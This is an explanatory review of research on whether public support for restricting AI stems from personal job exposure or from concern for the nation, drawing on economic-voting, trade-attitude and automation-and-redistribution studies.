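# Do AI policy preferences follow personal job exposure or concern for the nation as a whole?

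## The two motives and how researchers tell them apart

Governments are deciding how far to limit the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI), and people support limits for different reasons. Some expect AI to take their own job or cut their pay. Others think it is bad for the country, whatever it does to them. Political scientists call the first a pocketbook motive and the second a sociotropic motive. Many people presumably have both, but the balance affects which political alliances can form and how long they last. Workers who want to protect one trade may stop pushing for limits once that trade is safe, while people who worry about the country would still have a reason to continue. Research on these motives began with studies of elections, long before modern AI.

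### Pocketbook and sociotropic judgements

American governing parties tend to lose votes when the economy does badly. The political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet used surveys of individual voters to test whether this happens because people who lose a job or some income punish whoever is in power. In *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior* (1979), they found that personal economic grievances had hardly any influence on voting in congressional elections between 1956 and 1976. In *Sociotropic Politics* (1981), they found that the idea that citizens vote on the nation's economic situation fitted the surveys better than the idea that they vote on their own.

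The same terms apply to policies. Someone with a pocketbook motive judges a policy by its expected effect on their own job, income or bills, while someone with a sociotropic motive judges it by its perceived effect on the country as a whole.

Kinder and Kiewiet warned readers not to equate "sociotropic" with "unselfish". In a passage that Mutz and Kim (2017) quote in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, they ask readers to regard the difference between sociotropic and pocketbook voting "not as one of motivation, but as one of information". A selfish voter may look at national unemployment because it predicts next year's wages better than last year's wages do. Lockerbie (2006), in *Economics and Politics*, names several later scholars who equated the two ideas. He also reprints six interpretations of sociotropic answers by the political scientist Robert Lane, most of which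 involve no altruism. For instance, people may use national news to judge policies whose effect on themselves they cannot see, or they may reason that nobody can enjoy low inflation unless everybody does. Kiewiet and Michael Lewis-Beck repeated the warning thirty years later in *No Man is an Island* (2011).

Schaffer and Spilker (2019), in *Self-interest versus sociotropic considerations*, distinguish two kinds of preference that are both called "sociotropic." A "true" sociotropic preference comes from concern for others, while people with an "obfuscated" self-interested preference use the country's fortunes as a stand-in for their own. A survey answer such as "AI is bad for the country" could reflect either.

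Kinder and Kiewiet noted that people may also judge politics at a level between the personal and the national, by what happens to a group they belong to, such as a union, a profession or an ethnic community. A lorry driver about to retire who wants to protect lorry-driving jobs for younger colleagues has neither a pocketbook motive nor, strictly, a sociotropic one.

### Exposure and subjective risk

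Researchers looking for a pocketbook motive first have to work out who stands to lose, and they have two common ways of doing it.

Occupational exposure is a researcher's score for how many of an occupation's tasks a technology can do or assist with. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, build one from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 923 occupations into tasks. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. It scores ½ if that would need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if AI offers no such gain. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by working time. Suppose a bookkeeper spends half the week on tasks that score 1, a fifth on tasks that score ½ and the rest on tasks that score 0. The bookkeeper's exposure is then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The ½ is a convention,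 and Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle what it should be. They also say that exposure is not displacement, adoption or a forecast of wages.

Subjective risk is a worker's own estimate of the chance of losing work or pay to AI. Researchers measure it with survey questions, which vary, and some are imprecise. *What is Work For?* (2026) uses a four-item index of personal threat, which includes the likelihood that AI will "replace or significantly change" the respondent's job within ten years. A worker who expects a significant change for the better could score high on that item. But the survey does measure personal and national threat separately, with a five-item index for the threat to national jobs, the economy, politics and the country generally.

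Exposure and subjective risk can differ for several reasons. The most obvious is that exposure scores don't distinguish between workers AI helps and workers it harms. If software halves the time a translation takes, a translator may lose half her work or take on twice as many clients, and her score is the same in both cases. She also knows things an occupational average leaves out, such as her employer's plans, her contract and how close she is to a pension. She may also be wrong about her prospects, or never have thought about them. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) notes that the term can also mislead, since a worker who reads that her occupation is "highly exposed" may reasonably take it to mean that her job is in danger.

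The exposure scores are also unreliable. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers still use a set of scores from 2023, which rated work against what GPT-4 could do. The method breaks jobs into separate tasks, so it leaves out much of the judgement, trust and unwritten know-how that jobs involve. When another team had three newer models apply the same scoring rules, the models' average exposure scores differed 3.6-fold.

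### What people might want done

"Support for regulating AI" can mean support for several kinds of policy. Restrictions slow, limit, tax or ban the development or use of a technology, as would a law requiring a human driver in every driverless lorry. Compensation helps people who lose out because of the technology without restricting it, for example through longer unemployment benefits for lorry drivers who lose their jobs. Either policy might satisfy a driver with a purely pocketbook motive, depending on how generous the benefits are.

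The other distinction is between workplace AI rules and AI safety regulation. Workplace AI rules bind employers in how they use AI, for example by forbidding a haulage firm to dismiss a driver on the decision of software alone. AI safety regulation binds developers and is meant to prevent severe harm, for example by requiring them to test, before release, whether their most capable models could help someone make a biological weapon. The driver can want protection from dismissal without having an opinion on model testing, and a biologist with a secure job can want the testing without ever thinking about workplace rules.

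Both laws limit AI in some way, so both count as restriction in the broad sense. If survey researchers ask only whether government should "limit AI," the driver and the biologist will both say yes, though they agree on very little.

### The standard test

The usual way to weigh the motives needs only one survey. A researcher records whether each respondent wants restriction, looks up the exposure score of that person's occupation, and asks whether AI harms the country. The next step is a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome differs with one characteristic while holding the others fixed:

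support = a + b × exposure + c × belief

Here *b* is the difference in support between exposed and unexposed workers who hold the same belief about the country, and *c* is the difference between workers who hold that belief and those who don't, given the same exposure. If *c* is large and *b* is close to zero, researchers conventionally conclude that people judge AI by its effect on the nation.

An invented example shows the problem with that conclusion. Suppose 80 of 100 exposed workers believe that AI harms the country, compared with 40 of 100 unexposed workers. In both groups, 70% of believers and 20% of non-believers want restriction.

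| | Exposed | Unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Believe AI harms the country | 80 | 40 |
| Believers who want restriction | 56 | 28 |
| Do not believe it | 20 | 60 |
| Non-believers who want restriction | 4 | 12 |
| All who want restriction | 60 | 40 |

Exposed workers are 20 points more likely to want restriction, but the gap disappears when we compare workers who hold the same belief. Among believers, 70% of both exposed and unexposed workers want restriction. Among non-believers, 20% of both groups do. The regression gives *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.5, which seems to support only the sociotropic motive.

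Suppose that exposure is the reason twice as many exposed workers hold the belief. People who fear for their jobs may seek out bad news about AI, or readily assume that what hurts them hurts everyone. Had these workers not been exposed, only 40% of them would believe that AI harms the country, and their support for restriction would be 40% instead of 60%. Exposure then accounts for the whole 20-point gap in support, because it raises belief by 40 points and belief raises support by half as much (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). Self-interest affects support through the belief, and *b* = 0 means only that it has no other effect on support. Statisticians call a variable like this belief a mediator. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) classes it as a "bad control" for estimating the full effect, since controlling for it leaves only the part of the effect that doesn't pass through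 it.

The same table could arise if exposure had no effect. Perhaps the exposed workers mostly live in big cities and read newspapers hostile to technology companies, and the newspapers produced the belief. Then *b* = 0 is correct. *DoWhy* (2021), which describes a software library for causal analysis, gives an example of this problem in which an analyst controls for a variable, gets a precise estimate of zero, and cannot tell from the data whether the zero is an error. The analyst would need outside knowledge or a randomised experiment to find out.

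The policy preference may also shape the belief instead of resulting from it, in which case *c* is too large as well. Fordham and Kleinberg (2012) raised this objection in *How Can Economic Interests Influence Support for Free Trade?*, and it became central to the dispute over the same test in trade research.

Even if exposure causes the belief, some doubt about motive remains, because people get evidence about AI's effects from their jobs as well as a personal stake in them. A bookkeeper who watches a program finish her day's work in a minute has learned something about the national economy. She might conclude, without considering her own wages, that the country faces trouble.

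Kinder and Kiewiet faced a version of the mediator problem in 1981. Earlier studies of economic voting had all controlled in some way for voters' party identification. They pointed out that hardship might change party identification too, in which case controlling for it would hide part of hardship's effect. They therefore analysed changes in partisanship as well as changes in votes.

Another weakness of the regression is that exposure and belief are rarely measured equally well. Exposure is a rough estimate based on occupation, and random error in it will tend to pull *b* towards zero. Belief is the respondent's own answer, given minutes before or after the question about policy. Lockerbie found a comparable imbalance in the voting research. The personal questions were about whether a family was better or worse off, while most of the national ones mentioned the government or the parties,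 which gave the national questions an advantage in predicting votes. The 1992 American National Election Study had almost identically worded questions about the effect of federal economic policy on the respondent's family and on the nation. With those two questions, personal and national judgements predicted the presidential vote about equally well (0.24 and 0.23 on a common scale).

### What experiments add

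In an information experiment, researchers give randomly chosen respondents a fact, article or video and compare their answers with those of respondents who didn't receive it. One group might read that AI will cut jobs in their own line of work, another that it will cut jobs across the country, and a third might read nothing. Because the groups are assigned at random, existing opinions cannot explain a difference between them. This is why Mutz and Kim argue that only an experiment can rule out the possibility that people's policy preferences shape their perceptions of national benefit. Experiments also separate the respondent's own fortunes from the country's, which usually move together in ordinary survey data.

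In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between proposals whose features vary at random. One AI bill might protect jobs in the respondent's occupation and raise prices, while the other protects no jobs and requires safety tests. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature changes the chance that respondents choose a bill. However, the estimates measure how people respond to the consequences described in the experiment, and respondents may not expect any real bill to have those consequences.

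Neither design measures motives directly. An article about national job losses may raise both the belief that AI harms the country and support for restricting it, but the support may have risen because readers became afraid for their own jobs. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, show that a change in a belief can neither establish nor rule out that the belief was the mechanism, unless the researcher adds further assumptions. Even an unchanged average belief is weak evidence against that mechanism, because some readers may have shifted one way and some the other.

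### What each motive predicts

If pocketbook motives drive support for restricting AI, that support should come mainly from workers who expect to lose from it. Exposed workers who expect to gain should oppose restriction. Workers' views should also change with their own prospects. A driver who retrains as a nurse should lose interest in restricting driverless lorries, and good national employment figures should not change the view of a driver whose own firm is cutting staff. A guaranteed income or a protective clause in a contract should weaken a worker's support even if everyone else's position stays the same. Such a guarantee can serve as a separate deal that satisfies one member of a coalition and removes its reason to support the rest. AI safety regulation should interest these workers only if it also slows the technology that threatens them, or if they fear that the harm it is meant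 to prevent would affect them personally.

If sociotropic motives dominate, supporters should come from every kind of occupation and from among the retired, and they should differ from non-supporters in how they think AI affects the country. News about national employment, prices or accidents should change their views. A personal guarantee should not change the views of the altruists among them, but it might well win over those who followed national conditions only for clues about their own future. Testing the effect of a guarantee is therefore a better way to tell these two groups apart than asking any further question about the nation.

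Support for compensation does not reliably show whether people are worried about their own jobs or other people's. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) sets out two rival explanations of how using a chatbot for work tasks might affect political views. Users might come to fear for their own jobs, or they might become concerned about other people's. Both explanations predict more support for social programmes, but only the first predicts that users will fear for their own jobs, so researchers have to measure that fear separately.

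The most informative people are those whose own interest and view of the country point in opposite directions. In the invented example, 70% of the 40 unexposed workers who see national harm want restriction, compared with 20% of the 20 exposed workers who see none. This difference would be strong evidence for the sociotropic motive if the exposed workers expected AI to hurt them personally. But they may expect AI to raise their pay, in which case their own interest and their view of the country agree. An exposure score alone can't show which they expect.

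## American attitudes to foreign trade

Imports can put people out of work in much the same way as machines. A factory loses orders to a cheaper producer and lays off staff, while its former customers pay less. Political scientists have studied opposition to trade, mostly among Americans, for far longer than they have studied opposition to AI. Economic theory also makes fairly definite predictions about which workers lose from imports. If those workers are the main opponents of trade, personal financial interest is probably a strong motive.

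### Which workers should oppose trade

In the factor-endowments, or Heckscher-Ohlin, model, the effect of trade on a worker's pay depends on the worker's skill. Compared with most of the world, the United States has many highly skilled workers and few unskilled ones. When it trades more, it specialises in goods that take a lot of skill to make, so employers compete for skilled workers and their pay rises. It imports more of its other goods, so demand for unskilled workers falls, and their pay falls too. Because the model assumes that workers can move freely between industries, pay changes even in businesses that don't compete with imports. For example, an unskilled restaurant worker's pay falls because laid-off factory workers start applying for restaurant jobs.

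The specific-factors (Ricardo-Viner) model assumes that workers cannot easily leave their industry, at least for a while, so the effect of trade on them depends on whether that industry exports or competes with imports. This implies that workers in exporting industries will favour trade whatever their skill, and that workers in industries competing with imports will oppose it more than those in industries not exposed to foreign trade.

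The skill and industry models give opposite predictions for some people. An engineer at a struggling steel mill should favour trade because of her skill but oppose it because of her industry. The predictions are reversed for a cleaner at an aircraft manufacturer. Which model applies may depend on how far ahead people look, since the engineer could probably change industries within ten years but not by next month.

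Early surveys gave some support to self-interest. According to a later review by Mansfield and Mutz, Scheve and Slaughter (2001) measured Americans' skill by education and average earnings in their occupation, and found that skilled people were more in favour of trade but that the industry people worked in made no difference. Mayda and Rodrik (2005) compared people across countries and found patterns that fitted the factor-endowments model and, more loosely, the specific-factors model. However, they had to infer people's industries from their occupations, and often could not identify a single one. They also found that social status, relative income and values mattered more than anything in either model.

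Much of the evidence for the factor-endowments model was that educated people favor trade, but this could have other causes. In *Learning to Love Globalization* (2006), Hainmueller and Hiscox compared working people with people who were retired or had no job. If educated people favor trade because it raises their wages, education should make much less difference among retired people. They found that it made about as much difference in both groups, and attributed this to college students hearing economists' arguments for trade. Retirement is an imperfect test, though, because people may keep the opinions they formed while working.

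### The 2004 and 2007 surveys

None of these researchers had asked people what they thought trade did to the country. Mansfield and Mutz (2009), in *Support for Free Trade*, did so in two nationally representative surveys of Americans who were working or temporarily unemployed. One was conducted by telephone in the summer of 2004, with 1,084 people in the largest analysis of workers, and the other online in the summer of 2007, with 1,995.

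In 2004, respondents said whether the government should encourage or discourage trade, and whether it should negotiate more agreements like NAFTA, the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 2007, respondents answered the same two questions and three more, about globalisation, foreign investment and the World Trade Organization. Mansfield and Mutz averaged each person's answers into a score of support for trade, on a five-point scale in 2004 and a four-point scale in 2007.

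They measured skill by education and by the average wage in the respondent's occupation. For the respondent's industry, they used official figures on imports and exports relative to output. They also asked respondents to rate the effect of trade on the nation from 1 ("hurt a lot") to 5 ("helped a lot"), and to rate its effect on their own family's finances in the same way. The most common answer about the family was that trade had made no difference, which is plausible because most Americans work in industries with no foreign trade.

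Mansfield and Mutz used a regression of the kind described earlier to compare measures of self-interest with a belief about the country as predictors of support for trade. They began with the measures of self-interest alone. Neither occupational wages nor industry had a statistically significant effect. In 2004 they also asked whether the respondent's workplace imported, exported, supplied firms that did, or sent work abroad, and the answers didn't predict views on trade either. Education did predict them. When they added the belief about the country, the regression explained 25% of the variation in support in 2004, up from 8%, and 45% in 2007, up from 7%.

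The table gives their estimates from the regressions that include both beliefs. Each belief coefficient is the difference in support associated with a one-point higher answer on the five-point question.

| | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade has helped the country | 0.297 | 0.257 |
| Trade has helped my family | 0.247 | 0.101 |
| Imports in own industry | −0.090 (not significant) | 0.040 (not significant) |
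| Exports in own industry | 0.076 (not significant) | −0.043 (not significant) |
| Scale of support for trade | 1 to 5 | 1 to 4 |

Mansfield and Mutz conclude that people judge trade mainly by what they think it does to the nation. The table fits that conclusion, but the personal effect is not small, particularly in 2004. They calculate that someone who thinks trade has helped their family "a little" is about 40% more likely to be a consistent supporter of trade than someone who sees no effect. The equivalent figure for helping the country was about 50%, from a regression that left out the family question.

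Exposure, meaning the facts about a worker's industry and occupation, did not predict opinions on trade. People's own sense of whether trade had helped or hurt them predicted those opinions fairly well. Mansfield and Mutz don't treat this sense as a clean measure of self-interest, because people who hear a lot of criticism of trade may blame it for money troubles that have another cause. Their worry is reasonable, but people could also get their view of the national economy from the same criticism.

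Another weakness of the 2007 result is that, in one of the five questions used to measure support, respondents were asked whether globalisation is good or bad for the United States. Their answers would be nearly the same as the belief that was supposed to explain support, that trade helps the country. This overlap must account for some of the 45%, and it favours the national belief over the personal one. The 2004 measure doesn't have this problem, and the gap between the two beliefs was smaller that year.

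### What education stands for

Education was the only measure of skill that predicted support for trade, so Mansfield and Mutz examined why. They repeated the comparison with retired people and got the same result as Hainmueller and Hiscox. They then tested whether education raises support because college students learn economists' arguments. In 2007 they asked respondents whether they had ever taken an economics course and whether they knew that economists think free trade is good for the economy. Either one raised predicted support by only 2 to 3%, and education still predicted support after they controlled for both.

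Their own explanation involved attitudes to outsiders. They measured isolationism with five statements, one of which was that the country should stay out of world affairs. To measure ethnocentrism, they asked people to rate white, black and Hispanic Americans on qualities such as hard work and trustworthiness, then calculated how much higher each person rated their own group than the others. They also asked three questions about whether American culture and citizens were superior.

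Before the researchers controlled for any beliefs or attitudes, people who had attended graduate school scored 0.34 higher on support for trade than people with no education beyond high school. The gap fell to 0.18 when they controlled for the belief about the country, to 0.12 when they added the family question and the questions on economics, and to 0.03, no longer distinguishable from zero, when they added the three attitudes. The researchers conclude that educated Americans favour trade because they feel less anxiety about out-groups, not because they have skills that trade rewards.

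"Out-group anxiety" may be too strong a name for this. Both indexes were standardised, and isolationism had more than three times the effect of ethnocentrism (−0.099 against −0.029). Someone can oppose America policing the world without being anxious about foreigners. Jobs may also affect trade views through these attitudes, since a secure, well-paid job might make a person more relaxed about foreigners. Still, the finding makes it hard to use education as evidence for the pocketbook motive.

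### Interests that work through groups

Fordham and Kleinberg reexamined the data that Mansfield and Mutz had used and argued that it was too early to dismiss economic interests. In a passage that Mutz and Kim quote, Fordham and Kleinberg describe how people could first adopt a position on trade from an organisation or political advocate they feel attached to, and only then decide that trade is bad for the country and for their own family. If so, both belief coefficients in the table are too large.

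They also argued that most researchers define self-interest too narrowly. People's fortunes depend on the groups they belong to, so their economic position can affect their views indirectly. For example, a schoolteacher in a steel town doesn't compete with imports, so under the narrow definition she is unaffected by trade. But if the mill closes, families will leave, her school may lose staff and her house will be worth less. Her colleagues and neighbours may also persuade her that trade is ruining the country.

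Industry could influence trade attitudes by shaping people's beliefs about how trade affects the nation, in which case controlling for those beliefs could hide its influence. Mansfield and Mutz's published results allow a partial test of this. They ran the regression with and without those beliefs, and industry made no significant difference in either case, so the lack of a significant effect isn't just a result of controlling for them.

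This near-zero estimate is imprecise, however, so the survey can rule out a very large effect of industry but not a moderate one. If two workers' industries export equally but one industry faces ten times as much import competition relative to its output, the 2007 estimate without beliefs implies that the worker in that industry scores about 0.07 lower on support for trade. The 95% margin of error runs from about 0.28 lower to 0.13 higher. A difference of 0.28 would be nearly as large as the effect of one step on the question about the country.

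Self-interest is harder to test for a schoolteacher in a mill town, because the industry she works in doesn't show her stake in the mill. Mansfield and Mutz did find one group difference in 2004, when people with a union member in the household were about 35% more likely to oppose trade. Most of the union members worked in sectors that imports don't threaten, such as education, so Mansfield and Mutz think unions influenced them by supplying information. Fordham and Kleinberg's argument suggests that members may instead have sided with fellow workers whose jobs were at risk. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither explains why union households were no different from others in 2007.

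Research comparing places, which the political scientist Jeffry Frieden reviews in *Attitudes, Interests, and the Politics of Trade* (2022), gives Fordham and Kleinberg more support. American regions that lost many manufacturing jobs to imports have tended to become more protectionist and to vote for candidates hostile to trade, and researchers have found similar patterns in other rich countries. Many of these studies use an outside event, such as China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which makes it more plausible that imports caused the change. Serlin, a researcher at King's College London, uses a model that accounts for geography to estimate how much each place should gain from freer trade, and finds that these estimates predict voters' support for it.

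Frieden thinks the regional and individual findings may both be right. Most people's views may have little to do with their own jobs, yet people whose town suffers may turn against trade even if they keep their own jobs. He admits nobody has a good account of how this happens. One suggested explanation is home ownership, since homeowners lose when the local economy declines, whatever industry they work in. If that is the main reason, the motive is still financial self-interest, but researchers who look only at occupations will miss it.

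Using survey evidence, Stantcheva (2023) found in *Understanding of Trade* that Americans' exposure to trade shapes their policy views both directly and by changing what they believe about its wider effects. This suggests that beliefs about how trade affects the nation depend partly on personal circumstances, as Fordham and Kleinberg suspected. Mansfield and Mutz's surveys show that a worker's industry and wages are poor guides to what that worker thinks about trade, but they measured only some economic interests, so they don't show that such interests are unimportant.

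### When people follow their own interests

A national survey can miss self-interest if few respondents have much at stake. If imports threaten 5% of workers, and the threat makes them 20 percentage points more likely to oppose trade, average opposition across the survey rises by only one point, which is too little to notice.

*Economic Explanations for Opposition to Immigration* (Malhotra, Margalit and Mo, 2013) examines the H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire skilled foreign professionals, many of them Indian technology workers. American technology workers therefore compete unusually directly with the people it admits. To reach enough of them, the researchers sampled counties with large technology industries. Within the technology sector, they found a sizeable relationship between economic threat and opposition to immigration. They concluded that competition for jobs matters a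 good deal to the people who face it, but that too few people face it for general surveys to detect the effect. Foreigners who come to work may provoke reactions that imported goods don't, but the point about sampling applies to any policy that mainly harms a small group.

Mansfield, Mutz and Brackbill (2016), in *Effects of the Great Recession on American Attitudes Toward Trade*, looked at people who had lost their jobs. They interviewed a sample of American workers in the summer of 2007, just before the recession, and interviewed 923 of them again in the summer of 2009. Comparing each person's answers in the two years rules out explanations based on things that stay the same, such as upbringing. Support for trade fell modestly, although in a January 2008 poll fewer than 5% of Americans blamed trade for a possible recession.

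People who lost their jobs did not generally turn against trade, but those from industries where imports exceeded exports did. Their support fell by about 0.6 points more, on the four-point scale, than that of people who lost jobs in industries without foreign trade. The specific-factors model predicts this, and the effect is large. However, the estimate rests on nine of the 72 respondents who lost their jobs between the interviews; 58 of the others had worked in industries without foreign trade. With numbers this small, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

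Because so few people were in this position, their change of mind lowered average support in the whole sample by only about 0.01. Mansfield and colleagues give more weight to growing anxiety about the future, which they count among the "non-material" causes. But they measured this anxiety by asking people how much they feared that trade would cost them, or another member of their household, a job. This comes close to measuring subjective risk, and a worker who opposes trade out of that fear has a pocketbook motive, even if the fear is exaggerated.

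This anxiety probably doesn't explain much of the decline either. They report that someone whose anxiety rose by the average amount, 0.18 points, became about 0.12 points less supportive of trade. But their coefficient of −0.060 per point implies a fall of only about 0.01. The larger figure presumably includes other changes over the two years. Even with everything they measured included, the regression leaves about 0.15 points of the decline among non-union workers unexplained.

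The recession results don't fit a simple sociotropic account either. If people were judging trade by its effect on the economy, those who thought in 2007 that it helped the economy should have wanted more of it during a slump, but their support fell as much as everyone else's.

### What people know about winners and losers

Self-interest might also not show in people's trade preferences because they don't know which policies would benefit them. Rho and Tomz (2015), in *Why Don't Trade Preferences Reflect Economic Self-Interest?*, found that most voters don't understand the economic consequences of protectionism. An unskilled worker who has never heard that trade might lower her wages won't oppose it for that reason.

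Rho and Tomz ran experiments in which they told people how trade barriers affect different groups' incomes. This information made people more likely to prefer the policy that served them, but also more sensitive to the interests of others. The first effect was larger, so voters' opinions would follow their own interests more closely if they knew more about who gains and who loses.

In another of their experiments, people read the standard economic argument that free trade makes the country as a whole richer. Support for protectionism fell sharply, and opinions became less closely related to personal interests. This suggests that the balance between the motives can change. A campaign that tells workers which of them will lose should produce more opposition based on self-interest, while one about the whole economy should make people focus less on their own gains and losses.

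Later experiments suggest that people don't accept good news about trade so easily. Alfaro, Chen and Chor (2023), in *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?*, surveyed about 18,000 Americans in annual rounds from 2018 to 2022. People who read that trade had eliminated manufacturing jobs became more favourable to limits on it, but so did people who read about new jobs in exporting industries or about lower prices, particularly Republicans. By then Donald Trump had made trade a partisan issue, which might explain why Republicans resisted the message, though the difference from Rho and Tomz's result could also come from the wording.

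As with other information experiments, it is unclear whether the news about factory jobs appealed to people's concern for their own jobs or for the nation as a whole. Rho and Tomz's experiments are more helpful on this point because the two researchers told people how the gains and losses fall on particular groups.

### Favouring one's own country

Mutz and Kim designed an experiment to test whether beliefs about the nation change opinions on trade. Mansfield and Mutz had assumed that they do, and Fordham and Kleinberg had questioned it. In October 2013, Mutz and Kim asked a national sample about its general views on trade. About two months later, they asked 2,350 of the same people about a particular trade policy. They told each person, at random, that the United States would gain jobs and its trading partner would lose them, that the reverse would happen, or that both countries would gain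 jobs. They also varied the number of jobs, from one to 1,000.

In the experiment, average support was 69% higher when the United States gained jobs than when it lost them, so beliefs about national effects can change opinions. Fordham and Kleinberg may still be right that opinions also shape those beliefs, and the experiment doesn't show how much that contributed to the pattern in the 2004 and 2007 surveys.

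The small numbers of jobs also help to separate altruists from people who follow national conditions only for clues about their own future. In a country with well over 100 million workers, a worker can infer almost nothing about her own job from a policy that eliminates a few jobs, unless she takes it as a sign of larger losses to come. Yet people strongly opposed such policies even when only one American would lose a job. This looks more like loyalty to other Americans than disguised self-interest.

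Most people put American workers ahead of foreign ones. Only 22% supported a trade policy under which one American would lose a job and 1,000 people in the other country would gain one, though anyone who valued all workers equally would have supported it. Mutz and Kim call this preference "compatriotism". One person explained, "Since I'm an American, I favor Americans working." The preference was strongest among people who thought Americans superior to others, but even those who rejected that idea put Americans first. When asked what they had been thinking, some people expressed hostility toward foreigners, while others felt sorry for them.

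When Americans gained jobs from the policy, respondents on average supported it equally whether the trading partner gained or lost jobs. But two groups supported it more when the partner lost jobs: people who think some social groups should dominate others, and people who see trade as a contest in which one country's gain is the other's loss.

A sociotropic motive needn't be generous or favour any particular policy. Someone who puts the country first might want limits on AI because they expect it to cost American jobs, or oppose limits because they fear another country will take the lead. In a related argument about trade policy under President Trump, Frieden and Lake (2026) say that researchers should look beyond special interests and study how rival ideas of the national interest compete and become policy.

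Frieden is wary of relying on survey experiments here because they show only that a prompt changes what people tell a researcher, not that it changes how they vote. Mutz and Kim's respondents also had no reason to doubt the job figures they were given. In a real dispute, each side would offer its own figures, and people might believe whichever suited them.

### The conditions for each motive

Americans let their own jobs guide their views when the threat was direct and easy to trace to a policy, as it was for technology workers facing competition from visa holders. Losing a job had the same effect when imports were likely to make new work harder to find. People also became more self-interested when they were told who would gain and who would lose. Otherwise, they relied more on what they thought trade did to the country, even when the number of jobs at stake was too small to affect them.

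Self-interest may have seemed to have little effect on attitudes to trade partly because imports directly threaten so few people. In both national surveys, most respondents worked in industries without foreign trade and had little personally at stake. A technology like AI that can do tasks in many industries could give far more workers a reason to think of their own jobs first, if they recognise the threat.

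## Workers threatened by robots and computers

Computers and industrial robots have changed work in most industries, so self-interest should be easier to detect in attitudes toward these machines than toward trade. Researchers have mostly looked for it in demands for government help, and only recently in demands to slow the machines' adoption.

Almost all of the evidence in these studies predates the spread of chatbots. The workers most at risk from earlier machines were also different, mainly people who did routine work. *What is Work For?* found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Reactions to earlier automation may therefore be a poor guide to reactions to AI.

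### Redistribution as insurance

The leading theory, which Haslberger and colleagues call the risk-insurance framework, treats the welfare state as a kind of insurance. Workers whose tasks a machine can do are more likely to lose their jobs, and if they realise this, they should want more generous support for people who lose their income.

Suppose a government proposes to tax every worker an extra $1,500 a year and pay $15,000 to anyone who loses a job. A clerk with a 2% chance of losing her job would get back $300 a year on average, so the scheme is a bad deal for her. If new software raises her risk to 12%, she would get back $1,800 on average, so she should support it. She might support it at a somewhat lower risk, because the money would matter more to her once she had no wage.

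Thewissen and Rueda (2019), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, tested the theory with survey answers from 64,639 people in 17 Western European countries between 2002 and 2012. They measured exposure by routine task intensity, an index that is higher the more an occupation consists of tasks with step-by-step rules:

index = log(routine tasks) − log(manual tasks) − log(abstract tasks)

The index has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across occupations. Office clerks score highest, at 2.24, and general managers lowest, at −1.52. Drivers score just above managers, at −1.50. Their low score shows how closely the index is tied to the technology of its time, since its designers did not have driverless lorries in mind.

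Respondents said on a five-point scale whether they agreed that the government should reduce differences in income. Each extra point on the index of routine work was associated with 0.042 more support, after controls for income, education, union membership and other characteristics. By that estimate, an office clerk's support would be about 0.16 higher than that of an otherwise similar general manager, slightly less than the gap between union members and non-members. When Thewissen and Rueda compared several occupational risks, a one-standard-deviation rise in routine work raised support by 0.05, or 1.4% of the average answer. This was about twice the effect of having skills that are hard to use elsewhere, and somewhat smaller than the effect of education.

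The effect is small, but it rises with income, as the theory predicts. It was 0.026 for people on half the average income and 0.059 for people on 175% of it. Well-paid routine workers have more to lose, so insurance is worth more to them. Thewissen and Rueda suggest that these workers could form a coalition with low-paid workers in jobs that machines can't easily do, since both groups would have reasons to support redistribution.

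However, they didn't ask whether routine workers felt at risk, so they had to assume that this feeling links exposure to demand. An occupation may also shape its members' general outlook. To test for this, they checked whether routine work predicted trust in the police or the legal system, and it didn't. But they could not rule out every difference between people who become clerks and people who become managers. Their question was also about inequality, which people may want to reduce even if they never expect to need help themselves.

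Haslberger and colleagues report that most studies find more support for redistribution or unemployment benefits among workers whose jobs are at risk from technology. Few studies find more support for retraining among these workers, and some find less. These findings don't fit well with the expectation that threatened workers will ask for help adapting.

### Telling workers about automation

If the risk-insurance theory is right, workers who learn that machines threaten their jobs should want more compensation. The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested this in three American experiments, published in 2022 after first appearing in 2019. Respondents received information about automation in general or about the risk to their own job. Haslberger and colleagues report that the information changed what people believed about automation but not which policies they wanted.

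Zhang had also expected that people might become less hostile to trade and immigration once they knew that machines were the larger threat. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that they did not, and that their support for retraining programmes did not grow either. In a summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), Zhang says that greater awareness of automation did not "increase support for policies that will prepare workers for future technological disruptions".

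This is a serious problem for the theory but doesn't refute it. People are much less alarmed by reading that a machine could do their job than by seeing one brought into their workplace. Haslberger and colleagues point out that information experiments often fail to change behaviour in cases where real exposure to technology does. An average change of zero can also occur when people change in opposite directions and the changes cancel out.

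Another experiment provides evidence of such opposite changes. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed 5,147 workers and job seekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019. They told a random group that, according to research across several countries, robots had not reduced total employment. This reduced the group's worry about national unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. People already optimistic about technology then wanted less government intervention, those with neutral views wanted slightly more, and pessimists did not change their minds about policy.

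In the same survey, more than half of respondents expected digital technology to raise unemployment in their country, but only about a quarter were worried about losing their own job within five years. Both worries were associated with more demand for government action. Worry about one's own job was more closely related to that demand in the United States than in Germany, which Arntz and colleagues think may be because Americans have a weaker safety net. That would fit the insurance theory well, although a comparison of two countries can't establish it.

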